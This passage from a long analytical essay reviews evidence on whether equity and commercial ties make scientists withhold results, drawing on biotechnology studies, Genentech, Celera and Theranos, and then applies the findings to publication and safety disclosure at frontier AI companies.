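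Secrecy also affects trainees. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows in the life sciences, found that 23% had been refused information or materials behind published research. In an earlier survey, described in Issues in Science and Technology's *Managing the Triple Helix in the Life Sciences*, 34% of trainees whose advisers had company support felt constrained in discussing their results with other scientists. Most of these trainees presumably had no stake in the sponsor, so a company's interest in secrecy can constrain people who would not benefit from it.

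### Rivalry, effort and business

Scientists kept secrets long before biotechnology existed. Galileo announced discoveries as anagrams, which established that he was first without telling his rivals what he had found. Cohen and Walsh review research that found secrecy grew between the 1960s and the 1990s in experimental biology, and also in physics and mathematics, where fewer results can be sold. They also mention Chinese scientists who became reluctant to share avian flu samples because they felt foreign colleagues had not given them proper credit.

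In *Where Excludability Matters* (2007), Walsh, Cho and Cohen tried to measure how much rivalry, effort and commercial activity each contributed. In late 2004 they sent questionnaires to academic researchers in genomics and proteomics, the large-scale study of genes and proteins. They received 414 replies from a random sample and 93 from specialists in three heavily patented proteins.

Scientists in the random sample said that 18% of their requests to other academics went unfulfilled, but that they had failed to fulfil only 6% of the requests they received from academics. They may forget emails they never answered, or prefer not to count them. Whatever the reason, surveys that ask scientists only about their own withholding probably underestimate it.

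The researchers then estimated which factors predicted the number of refusals. Each additional laboratory competing to publish first was associated with about 8% more refusals, so five more would imply roughly 47% more. Each additional request per $100,000 of laboratory funding, a measure of the burden of requests, was associated with about 4% more. Scientists who published more also refused more often, perhaps because they had less time.

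Scientists with a history of business activity also refused more requests, but the size of the difference is unclear. A January 2007 draft puts it at only 1%, which could not have been statistically significant in a sample of this size. The variable was probably coded as 0 or 100 instead of 0 or 1. If so, commercially active scientists refused nearly three times as many requests as other scientists, and business activity would have about the same effect as having 13 extra rivals.

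Even that would not estimate the effect of equity, because business activity also covered negotiating rights to an invention, planning or starting a company, having a product on the market and receiving licensing income. More than a third of the sample had done at least one of these, but only 8% had a start-up based on their invention. Company research funding, which the researchers measured separately, had no statistically significant effect on refusals.

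When asked directly, scientists who had refused a request said that commercial concerns played little part. Walsh and colleagues trusted their statistical estimates more than these answers, because people tend to play down financial motives. For the same reason, an AI researcher's sincere statement that her shares do not affect her judgement would be weak evidence that they don't.

Suppliers still fulfilled about four-fifths of requests from academics, even though they often had to copy, pack and ship something to a potential rival without payment. Cohen and Walsh suggest that scientists comply because they expect favours in return or feel bound by a norm of sharing. But unfulfilled requests to other academics led to about one abandoned project a year for every nine researchers.

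### Following patents, mice and sponsors

Surveys taken at a single point in time cannot show whether commercial ties make scientists secretive, so several economists have looked for events that changed the legal or financial conditions around research without changing the discovery.

In a 2007 paper, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern studied 169 discoveries that scientists had both published in *Nature Biotechnology* and patented. The patent office typically takes years to grant a patent, so other scientists could read each paper before its authors had a patent to enforce. Murray and Stern compared citations before and after the grant, using similar papers without patents to account for how citations normally rise and fall as a paper ages. After a grant, citations were about 10% to 20% lower than they would otherwise have been.

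The patent grant did not change what the paper contained, so the fall in citations is good evidence that patents had some effect, but it is harder to establish what that effect was. Cohen and Walsh note that scientists may have kept using a patented finding but stopped citing it, to avoid revealing that they had no licence. They add that articles in *Nature Biotechnology* are closer to commercial use than most academic biology.

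Surveys suggest that patents rarely stop academic work. Only 5% of academics regularly checked for patents on what they used, about 1% had delayed or modified a project because of a patent, and none had abandoned one. To enforce a patent, the holder has to discover that someone is using the invention and then go to court, whereas a scientist can withhold a cell line by ignoring requests for it.

Access to engineered mice is a stronger test of how restrictions affect research. Philip Leder at Harvard, with funding from the chemical company DuPont, developed the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to be prone to cancer. He delayed his paper while applying for a patent, and Ralph Brinster and Richard Palmiter, who did not seek one, published similar work four months before him. Leder lost scientific priority, but Harvard and DuPont got the patent. DuPont then demanded regular progress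 reports, the right to review publications and a claim on future discoveries made with the mouse. These demands outraged many scientists who were used to exchanging mice freely.

In 1998 and 1999, the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made two kinds of engineered mice much easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compared later research using these mice with research using engineered mice whose terms of access had not changed. Easier access brought in new researchers and led to a wider range of projects. It did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which suggests that scientists did not need exclusive control to make the work worthwhile.

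The mouse study is the best evidence here that openness affects scientific progress. But the restrictions came from a company enforcing its patents, and the study did not examine what any scientist owned. It is therefore better evidence of the harm secrecy does than of the reasons for it.

In *Delay and Secrecy* (2015), Dirk Czarnitzki, Christoph Grimpe and Andrew Toole found that industry sponsorship led to more delay and secrecy among German academics, even after adjusting statistically for the possibility that scientists who attract company money would have been more secretive anyway. This strengthens the case that the American surveys detected a real effect of company funding. A sponsor can impose such restrictions by contract, whether or not the scientist owns shares in the company.

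### Publishing more while sharing less

On the whole, scientists with commercial ties don't publish fewer papers than other scientists, which suggests that the ties don't make them generally secretive. In the survey by Blumenthal and colleagues, faculty with company funding had published more peer-reviewed articles over three years than faculty without it (14.6 compared with 10.1). Companies may have sought out the most productive scientists, or the money may have helped them do more research.

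Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009) provide the most careful test in *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction*. They followed 3,862 academic life scientists over time and, like the survey researchers, had to account for productive scientists being more likely to patent. They gave extra weight to scientists who patented although their record made it seem unlikely, and to those who did not patent although it seemed likely. This made the two groups similar on the measured characteristics.

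Patenting still raised the rate of publication and slightly raised the quality of the papers. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the common worry that patenting harms public research output is "misplaced". A scientist with an unusually good idea may both patent it and publish several papers on it, and the weighting cannot fully correct for this. But a large harmful effect on the number of papers would be hard to reconcile with their results.

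They did find signs that scientists who patented were shifting towards questions of commercial interest. Walsh and colleagues found little of this among academics in general. When asked why they had chosen their latest major project, 97% rated scientific importance highly, and only 8% rated commercial potential highly. Among the 37 who worked on drugs and other therapies, however, about 20% rated commercial potential highly.

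Scientists can publish more while sharing less because a paper needs only enough evidence to persuade reviewers. The authors can keep the mice, cell lines, raw data and practical knowledge of how to make the experiment work, and use them for later papers. Sharing these would help competitors, so withholding them can even increase a laboratory's output.

Delay also barely changes a count of papers. Suppose a laboratory finishes six papers a year and starts holding each one for six months. It publishes three in the first year and six in every year after that, but other scientists always learn its results half a year late.

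Cohen and Walsh report that over two years, 7% of academic biomedical researchers had delayed publication by more than a month to protect the commercial value of a finding, and 4% had decided at least once not to publish a result for that reason. Counting a laboratory's papers would not reveal a single withheld result, however important it was.

The productivity advantage also did not extend to scientists who received more than two-thirds of their research support from industry. They published less than colleagues who received a smaller share, and their articles had less influence than those of scientists without company money. This may reflect the kind of applied work that companies pay for, but it is still a reason not to assume that scientists who work entirely for a company will publish as freely as academics with one corporate grant.

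### New rules on sharing data

Most of these surveys predate modern data-sharing rules. Since 2003 the NIH has required applicants for large grants to explain how they will share their data, and many journals now ask authors to deposit it in public databases. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014), a 2013 survey of 1,165 life scientists, found that 65% thought NIH policies had encouraged them to share.

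Of the scientists whose journals required data as an online supplement, 89% said they always submitted it. But enforcement was rare, and only 4% of scientists had ever appealed to a funder, journal or professional association when a colleague would not share. Pham-Kanter and colleagues thought some scientists might be formally complying by depositing data too disorganised for others to use.

Commercial considerations still discouraged some scientists from sharing. A fifth of respondents cited their university's material transfer agreements, the contracts that govern the exchange of materials such as mice and cell lines, and a quarter cited other university policies on technology transfer. Twenty-four percent admitted sometimes or always sending material without a required agreement, mostly because the paperwork took too long.

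The growth of public databases has given scientists a way to request data without depending on a rival who might ignore them. Between 2000 and 2013, the average number of requests a scientist received from colleagues over three years fell from 19.4 to 10.8, while the proportion of scientists who refused at least one did not change significantly. By 2013, scientists were also making an average of 8.4 requests to databases.

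Attitudes to data sharing seem to have improved too. *Changes in data sharing and data reuse practices and perceptions among scientists* compared international surveys from 2009–10 and 2013–14 and found scientists more willing to share in the later period. In *Predictors of clinical trial data sharing* (Rathi, Strait and colleagues, 2014), a 2012 survey of 317 clinical trial researchers, 84% of those with industry funding supported data sharing in principle, against 90% of those with government funding. The differences between funding groups were not statistically significant. Both studies asked for opinions, however, and researchers who approve of sharing may not share their own data.

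Scientists still compete for credit under the new rules. Geneticists whom Spector-Bagdady and her colleagues interviewed between 2020 and 2022 feared that if they had to release data early, rivals would publish first. Some complained that other scientists uploaded "just a fraction of the data" needed for a useful analysis. Companies, including the consumer testing company 23andMe, now also own some of the largest genetic databases. When choosing a database, researchers cared more about its size and ease of access than about later limits on publishing or sharing.

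### Looking for the effect of shares

Almost all of this research examines financial ties other than equity.

| Study | Financial tie | Conduct or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and colleagues, 1994–95 survey | Company research funding | Trade secrets, choice of topic, number of papers |
| Blumenthal and colleagues, 1997 | Company research relationships, and commercialisation of any kind | Delays over six months, refusals to share |
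| Campbell's survey of geneticists, 2002 | Commercial activity, including patenting | Refusals after publication |
| Walsh and colleagues, 2007 | Company funding, and business activity of any kind | Refusals to share |
| Murray and Stern, 2007 | Patents | Citations by other scientists |
| Azoulay and colleagues, 2009 | Patents | Number, quality and subject of papers |
| Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, 2015 | Company sponsorship | Delay and secrecy |
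| Murray and four colleagues, 2016 | A company's control over patented mice | Research by other scientists |

Blumenthal came closest to measuring equity in a 2006 paper, which used answers from the 2000 survey and counted more kinds of withholding. It found that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data in some way. According to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*, those who withheld data were more likely to have industry ties beyond research funding, such as consulting for a company or owning equity. This fits the idea that personal financial interests affect withholding, but the finding groups consultants on fixed fees with founders who own a fifth of the shares.

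Too few academics owned shares for most surveys to give reliable results about shareholders. Campbell and colleagues describe a review of disclosure forms at the University of California, San Francisco, for 1990 to 1999, in which 7.6% of principal investigators reported personal financial ties to industry. Equity accounted for 14% of those ties, which suggests that only about 1% of investigators held any. At that rate, a survey with 2,000 replies would include about 20 shareholders. The true percentage was probably higher, because California's rules covered only interests in the company sponsoring a scientist's research.

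Scientists who owned shares in a company often had other ties to it. A professor who founded a start-up might own a tenth of it, advise it for a fee, receive a research grant from it and be named on the patent it licensed. If she refused to share a cell line, a survey could not show which of these interests had influenced her, or whether she was only trying to beat another laboratory to a discovery.

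The sums were also much smaller than at frontier AI companies. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, 18% of academics had received some licensing income, but only about 5% had received more than $50,000 in total. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in equity has 200 times $50,000 at stake, so academics' behaviour is weak evidence of how people would behave with that much to lose.

A professor also doesn't usually face the threat of forfeiture, which accounted for most of what the researcher with $40 million in equity stood to lose by speaking out in the earlier example. If she publishes something that hurts her start-up, her shares may lose value, but she keeps her tenure and university salary. But the start-up may depend on a single discovery, so one paper can affect its value far more than it would affect the value of a trillion-dollar company. Unless she has signed the right away,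 she can publish without the company's approval, while a scientist employed by a company normally needs permission from managers who may own more of the company than the scientist does.

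## Why some biotechnology companies published and others kept results secret

Genentech's managers gave that permission as a matter of policy. Herbert Boyer, a biochemist at the University of California, San Francisco, and Robert Swanson, a venture capitalist, founded the company in 1976 to make human proteins in genetically engineered bacteria. It paid its scientists partly in stock. When it listed in October 1980, its share price rose from $35 to about $71 on the first day, and each founder's stake was worth roughly $66 million. By then, Genentech's scientists had published papers on how they made human insulin and growth hormone, and any rival could read them.

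Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, likened Genentech to a university biology department. Its scientists worked with academics and published their results, and it promoted them according to their reputation outside the company. Other companies did the opposite, and Stern quotes an executive who thought publishing was "just a waste of time". Genentech's scientists published even though they owned stock, so something other than stock ownership must explain much of the difference between companies.

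### Why Genentech could afford to publish

Genentech relied heavily on patents. It applied for them before its papers came out, so a rival who learned from a paper how to make insulin still risked a lawsuit for selling it. Applying first did not delay papers for long. The company announced its insulin at a press conference in September 1978, and the paper followed in early 1979. But patents can't fully explain why Genentech published, because it started before the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on engineered bacteria, when it didn't know how well the courts would protect it.

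A paper also left out much of what a competitor needed. Getting from an engineered bacterium to a drug took a factory, clinical trials and several years. Eli Lilly, which licensed Genentech's insulin, won approval to sell it in 1982.

Publishing helped biotechnology companies hire scientists. In the 1970s, most people who knew how to splice genes worked at universities and built their careers on papers. In a 1996 paper, Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby studied the most productive of these scientists, whom they called "stars". For an average biotechnology company, five papers written jointly by an academic star and the company's own scientists were associated with about five more products in development, 3.5 more on the market and 860 more employees. Companies that banned publishing could not have had such collaborations. But stars could choose which companies to work with and probably picked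 promising ones, so the papers may have contributed little to the growth. Stern notes that this research does not show which of several possible reasons explains why companies with stars did better.

Investors also had reason to like papers, because a young biotechnology company may have nothing to sell for ten years, and a peer-reviewed paper is some evidence that its technology works. Equity can therefore give scientists a reason to publish good results, which may raise the value of their shares, but it gives them no such reason to publish failed experiments.

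Drug regulators also required companies to submit data, but not to publish it. An American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe and effective before selling it, but the agency kept much of what it received confidential. The requirement still made publishing easier, because the company had to run the trials anyway. Companies also had a reason to publish, because doctors wanted to see results before they prescribed a new drug.

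### What scientists gave up to publish

If scientists value publishing, a company that allows it should be able to pay them less. This is hard to see in ordinary salary data, because the best scientists tend to earn more and also to work where they can publish.

Suppose a brilliant biologist is offered $100,000 by a company that forbids publishing and $80,000 by one that allows it. A less impressive colleague is offered $60,000 and $48,000 by two similar companies. If the brilliant biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the colleague takes the one that doesn't, a salary survey will show the publishing scientist earning $20,000 more, even though either of them would have to accept a 20% lower salary to publish.

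Stern solved this by comparing different job offers to the same person. A biologist's ability, training and reputation don't change from one offer to the next, so they can't explain why one employer offers her more than another. Between June 1998 and June 1999, he surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent research jobs, mostly after temporary postdoctoral posts. Of those who replied, 66 had at least two research offers, and they had 166 offers in total.

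Jobs that allowed publishing paid about the same as other jobs when Stern compared all the offers together, but about 25% less when he compared offers made to the same person. Among offers from non-university employers, the gap was about 14% and only marginally significant. The version he published in 2004 used 164 offers and found a gap of about 20%, according to Williams's lecture notes, *Scientific workforce* (2015).

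The discount gives companies a reason to allow publishing even if publishing doesn't help their research. Stern calculated that if salaries made up two-thirds of a company's research spending, paying scientists 20% less would let it employ nearly 15% more scientists of equal ability on the same budget.

Stern's estimate rests on few cases, however, because about 91% of the offers allowed publishing and only around ten did not. Comparing offers to one person also doesn't remove differences between employers, and a company that allows publishing may have better laboratories or more interesting colleagues. Stern adjusted for whether an offer included stock options, which made little difference, but he didn't adjust for their potential value, and a start-up could have offered a low salary with a valuable stake.

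Williams points out that scientists might also accept the discount because papers will help them get their next job, rather than because they love openness. *The Price of Silence*, a later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that people who valued publishing mainly for their careers wanted less extra pay to give it up than people who wanted to advance knowledge. Some would have given it up for nothing. A company that wants secrecy can therefore hire people who don't mind it, as well as paying others more.

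### Bargaining over disclosure

*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) models a negotiation between a company that wants profit and a scientist who wants money and recognition. Before the research starts, they agree on her pay, whether to patent the result and how much of it she may publish.

Let *d* be the amount she publishes and *b* the value to her of each unit of publication. The company earns Π if it has the market to itself and a smaller amount, π, if a rival enters. The probability that a rival enters is F, which rises with *d* and also depends on whether the company has a patent. The two sides do best by choosing the patent and the amount of publication that maximise

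*bd* − F × (Π − π)

and then using her pay to divide the gain.

Suppose a rival's entry would cost the company $60 million, and the scientist values publishing at $1 million. Without a patent, publishing raises the chance of entry by ten percentage points, which costs the company $6 million on average, so they agree to keep the result secret. With a patent, publishing raises the chance by only one point, which costs the company $600,000 on average, so they agree to publish and reduce her pay by $800,000. Both are then $200,000 better off.

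Stronger patents can lead to more publication because a patent reduces the harm a paper can do to the company. The patent also reveals part of the invention, so the paper may give away little more. Cetus, a California biotechnology company, patented and published its method for copying DNA, which won a Nobel Prize in 1993. Gans and colleagues cite a study of journal papers with industry authors, in which 54% of biotechnology papers had a matching patent, compared with 30% of nanotechnology papers.

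Gans and colleagues are less convincing when they infer that weaker patents made Human Genome Sciences, a company that searched for useful genes, more secretive. The company published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004. In between, the American patent office had tightened its rules on gene patents, and a joint statement by Bill Clinton and Tony Blair had cast doubt on such patents. But the company's patent applications rose over the same period, from 77 in 1999 to more than 100 a year, which is odd if it had lost faith in patents.

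In a footnote, they say that paying the scientist in equity would not change their results. The company and the scientist bargain to choose whatever is best for them jointly, so the form of her pay affects only how they divide the gain.

Equity could affect whether a scientist published if she decided alone. In the example without a patent, publishing would cost the company $6 million but give her something she valued at $1 million. If she owned 5% of the company, she would lose $300,000 by publishing, so she would still publish. If she owned 20%, she would lose $1.2 million, so she would keep the result secret. She would need to own more than one-sixth of the company for equity to change her decision, a stake that a founder might hold but an ordinary employee would not. Where managers must approve every paper, her stake matters less than theirs.

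The model also assumes that both sides know what there is to disclose. It does not cover a scientist who is the only person to know that a product has failed a test, and who could hide this from the company as well as the public.

### When the data are the product

Celera sold information about genes, so it had much more to lose than Genentech by giving its results away. The geneticist Craig Venter launched the company in 1998 to sequence the human genome (read the order of its chemical letters) faster than the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which posted its data online within 24 hours of producing it. Celera published a draft genome in 2001 but restricted what others could do with it.

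Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them free of charge for non-commercial research. Companies that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Everyone expected the public project to have sequenced the same genes by 2003, but Venter said his customers did not want to wait.

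*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) measured how the restrictions affected later research. For a time, 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes were available only from Celera. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each of these genes affects traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

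Part of that gap existed before Celera restricted anything, because the public project had first sequenced genes with known medical importance. Williams therefore followed Celera's genes over time and found that research on them increased once the public project had sequenced them. She also compared the 1,047 genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier research interest did not predict which year a gene became public, so the two groups should have been equally promising. Several years later, scientists still knew less about the genes that Celera had held for the extra year.

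Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. That is a large effect, given that they lasted two years at most and academics had free access. The estimate does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera, since competition from the company may have sped up the public project.

Celera's case is also weak evidence about the effects of equity pay. Even if Celera had paid its staff entirely in cash, it would still have had a commercial reason to restrict its data, because customers paid millions of dollars for access.

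### Theranos and the highly valued start-ups

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, had a different reason for secrecy. Holmes claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. By 2014, investors valued the company at about $9 billion, and Holmes owned around half. It had published almost nothing about its technology in scientific journals, saying it was protecting trade secrets. In 2015, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it ran most of its tests on ordinary machines bought from other companies. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

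Theranos held many patents, so by the reasoning of Gans and colleagues it could have published with little risk from imitators, but a paper would have exposed how poorly its technology worked. Theranos also faced weaker outside checks than Genentech. The FDA generally did not review tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself, and much of the company's funding came from wealthy families with little experience of diagnostics. Holmes's stake was valued at billions of dollars, which gave her a strong reason to hide the truth, though a founder with no shares might also lie to save her company and reputation.

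Before the newspaper investigation, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, had criticised Theranos's lack of published evidence. In 2019 he, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan examined 47 health companies that had reached a private valuation of at least $1 billion. They concluded that many had contributed little or nothing to the scientific literature. 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies accounted for a large share of the papers.

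A lack of papers does not mean that a company is hiding a failure, and it is weaker evidence of one at a software company than at a company that sells blood tests. Comparing companies is more informative. Nearly all start-ups of this kind pay staff in stock, so equity alone can't explain why 23andMe published so much and others so little. But the study did not compare them with companies that paid only in cash, so equity may still have made all of them somewhat more secretive. In 2026, researchers made a similar count of papers from AI start-ups.

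### What a stock market listing changes

Genentech kept publishing after it went public, but going public can change research in other ways. It lets employees sell their shares, spreads ownership among outsiders and gives managers a daily share price to worry about. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, tried to measure how going public affects inventors and their patents.

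Bernstein compared companies that completed a stock market listing with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because companies often list just after a breakthrough, when their next inventions are likely to be less impressive. In a draft of the same paper, Bernstein (2011) counted 1,488 companies that completed a listing and 323 that withdrew between 1985 and 2003, all with patents.

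Companies that withdraw may still have weaker prospects, so Bernstein also used movements in the Nasdaq stock index. If the index falls in the two months after a company applies, the company is more likely to call off its listing. Among the 25% of each year's applicants that faced the worst market movements, 74% completed their listings, compared with 85% of the rest. Apart from its effect on whether a company lists, a two-month dip should have little effect on how the company's patents compare with others in the same field over the next five years. As a check, Bernstein tested market movements after companies had made their decision and found that they did not predict later patent quality.

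Going public reduced the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. It did not change the number of patents.

In the 2011 draft, the patents of inventors who stayed at listed companies fell in quality by 48%, and inventors at these companies were about 18% more likely to leave. Listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies for their technology. In the published version, patents from these acquisitions made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after listing.

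One explanation is that the listing made inventors rich. Andrews (2013), writing for Stanford's business school, noted that top inventors often become millionaires overnight and then have little reason to stay. Another explanation is that stock market pressure leads managers to choose safer projects that are easier to explain to investors. Bernstein found some support for this second explanation. The fall in quality was smaller, and inventors were less likely to leave, at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to remove. He could not rule out that inventors' own incentives mattered too.

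Bernstein's sample included companies outside biotechnology. About 49% of the companies that listed were in computing and electronics, and 24% were in healthcare, medical equipment and drugs. He also measured patents, not papers or safety reports, and companies in both groups could pay their staff in stock. His results are therefore evidence about the effects of going public, not about whether equity makes scientists secretive.

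### When equity and publication coexisted

The biotechnology cases suggest five conditions that allow a company to pay scientists in stock and still let them publish. These conditions come from a few companies and one model, so they need testing elsewhere.

| Condition | Evidence from biotechnology | How to check it in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| The company can stop rivals from copying a product after publication | Genentech and Cetus had patents | Find out how soon a rival could sell a copy, and whether a court would stop it |
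| The company sells something other than the published knowledge | Genentech developed drugs, while Celera sold data | Ask whether customers would still pay after publication |
| Scientists want to publish and have other offers | Biologists had lower salary offers from employers that allowed it | Compare offers to the same person, including the value of any equity |
| Outsiders can withhold approval or money until they see evidence | Drug regulators could, but few people put Theranos to that test | Identify who can refuse, and what data they receive |
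| Publishing does not cost the people who decide more than they gain | Good results could attract investors, but Theranos had failures to hide | Multiply their stakes by the likely fall in value, and count published failures as well as successes |

An industry that doesn't meet the first two conditions would probably be secretive even if it paid everyone in cash, so its secrecy would be weak evidence that equity pay leads companies to withhold results. Equity would be a more likely cause if companies met the first four conditions and still withheld results, especially if the companies whose decision-makers held the largest stakes withheld the most.

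## Publication and safety disclosure at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies do not meet the first two of these conditions. If Anthropic published a better way to train models, OpenAI could try it within weeks, and a patent would offer little protection because Anthropic couldn't see how OpenAI trained its next model. The training method also accounts for much of the product's value, as the data did at Celera.

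Rivals learn little they can use from hearing that another company's model failed a safety test. If companies hide such results, their reasons probably have more to do with reputation, legal risk and the value of their shares than with keeping useful information from rivals.

### Counting papers

In a July 2026 bioRxiv preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, Ioannidis and his colleagues concluded that AI start-ups valued at $1 billion or more contribute very little to the scientific literature. Health companies showed a similar pattern in an earlier study by Ioannidis, in which 22 of the 47 companies had no highly cited medical papers, according to figures reported by Healthcare Dive.

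A count of start-ups is of limited use for judging frontier companies because it includes OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google DeepMind or Meta. Many AI start-ups also build products on other companies' models and have little research to publish. AI researchers tend to publish at conferences, as preprints or on company websites, so a count based on journals would miss most of their work.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for mentions of company funding. Companies had funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, the last year in the data.

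That fall is small, and a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. If the conferences grew by a third while the companies' share fell from 11% to 9%, companies would still have funded more papers. The method also misses papers by company staff who didn't name their employer as a funder, and the sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that big companies may be publishing more through their own channels, where OpenAI already publishes most of its work.

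In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers published at five conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined.

They also checked whether each paper provided seven things that help other scientists repeat an experiment, such as code, open data and details of the hardware. Across all papers, the share with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. University papers generally had better documentation than industry papers until 2017, but industry papers have usually done better since. Over the whole period, industry papers did better in 200 of 378 comparisons and university papers in 177, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

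So companies seem to have become a smaller presence at conferences while documenting their papers better. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly research that no longer gives them an advantage, so their authors can share the code. That would make the better documentation less encouraging than it sounds. As with the biologists who published more while sharing less, readers can't tell from the published papers what research has been withheld.

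The study also counts a paper as "industry" research if even one author works at a company of any kind, such as a bank. The figures therefore may not reflect what happened at the five or so companies that train frontier models. The researchers also counted a link to code as sharing it, without checking whether the code was complete.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Frontier companies now release much of their information in blog posts and system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) drew on these sources to score 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 kinds of information about their main model and how they managed it. The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

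Much of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the index. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the average would have been 49.

Some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic submitted one in 2024 but not in 2025, so the index's researchers had to compile its 2025 report from public documents.

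Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave outsiders what they would need to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results attract customers, while evidence of risk could help someone sue the company. Both incentives would also apply to a company that paid its staff in cash instead of equity.

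The index can't detect selective disclosure. A company that published all four of its risk tests could get the same score as one that published three and withheld the fourth. The index also gives information about water use the same weight as an evaluation of the model's risks.

A count of papers also misses another form of openness, the release of a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who downloads them can run and test the model without the developer's permission. Releasing them earns one point in the index. But weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

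Companies have also been slow to disclose simple numbers. Ritchie (2026) noted in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Altman and Amodei had both recently promised or called for openness. She proposed that AI companies start by publishing how much computing power they used to train each model. Three days earlier, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had written in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and that public estimates had typically been too high. These statements did not reveal the figure for any particular model.

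### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind is a clearer case of a company tightening its rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research.

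Equity is unlikely to explain the change. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and staff were receiving stock in Google's parent company when they published the research behind AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A single paper about Google's Gemini models would also barely move the parent company's share price. The main change was in competition. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google organised DeepMind more tightly around Gemini.

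The new publication rules may have driven some researchers away. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

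Those two figures are more than three years apart, so they don't show whether departures increased after the rules took effect. The leavers' destinations also suggest that many had other priorities. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the 2025 transparency index, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed less than Google about how they trained their models.

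Current and former staff gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including low morale, large cash offers and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public. For some researchers, equity elsewhere may have mattered more than the freedom to publish. Stern's biologists, by contrast, accepted lower salaries from employers that let them publish.

Departures could also make secrecy easier to maintain. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory. If the people who most wanted to publish left first, managers would face less resistance from those who remained.

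### Safety research that stays inside

Delaying a safety finding can leave users exposed to a danger or force another company to rediscover the problem, whereas delaying a paper on training methods mainly hurts other developers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects accounts of unpublished safety work from current and former staff at frontier companies. Its author is confident that the companies keep some of this research to themselves, but much less sure why.

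Two accounts seem to conflict on how much of its safety work OpenAI publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that the company did not publish most of their work. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said it published most of its research relevant to existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Both may be right, because French-Owen said most of the safety work he saw concerned practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

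Gao also said he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. A former OpenAI policy researcher said getting approval had become harder over the years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

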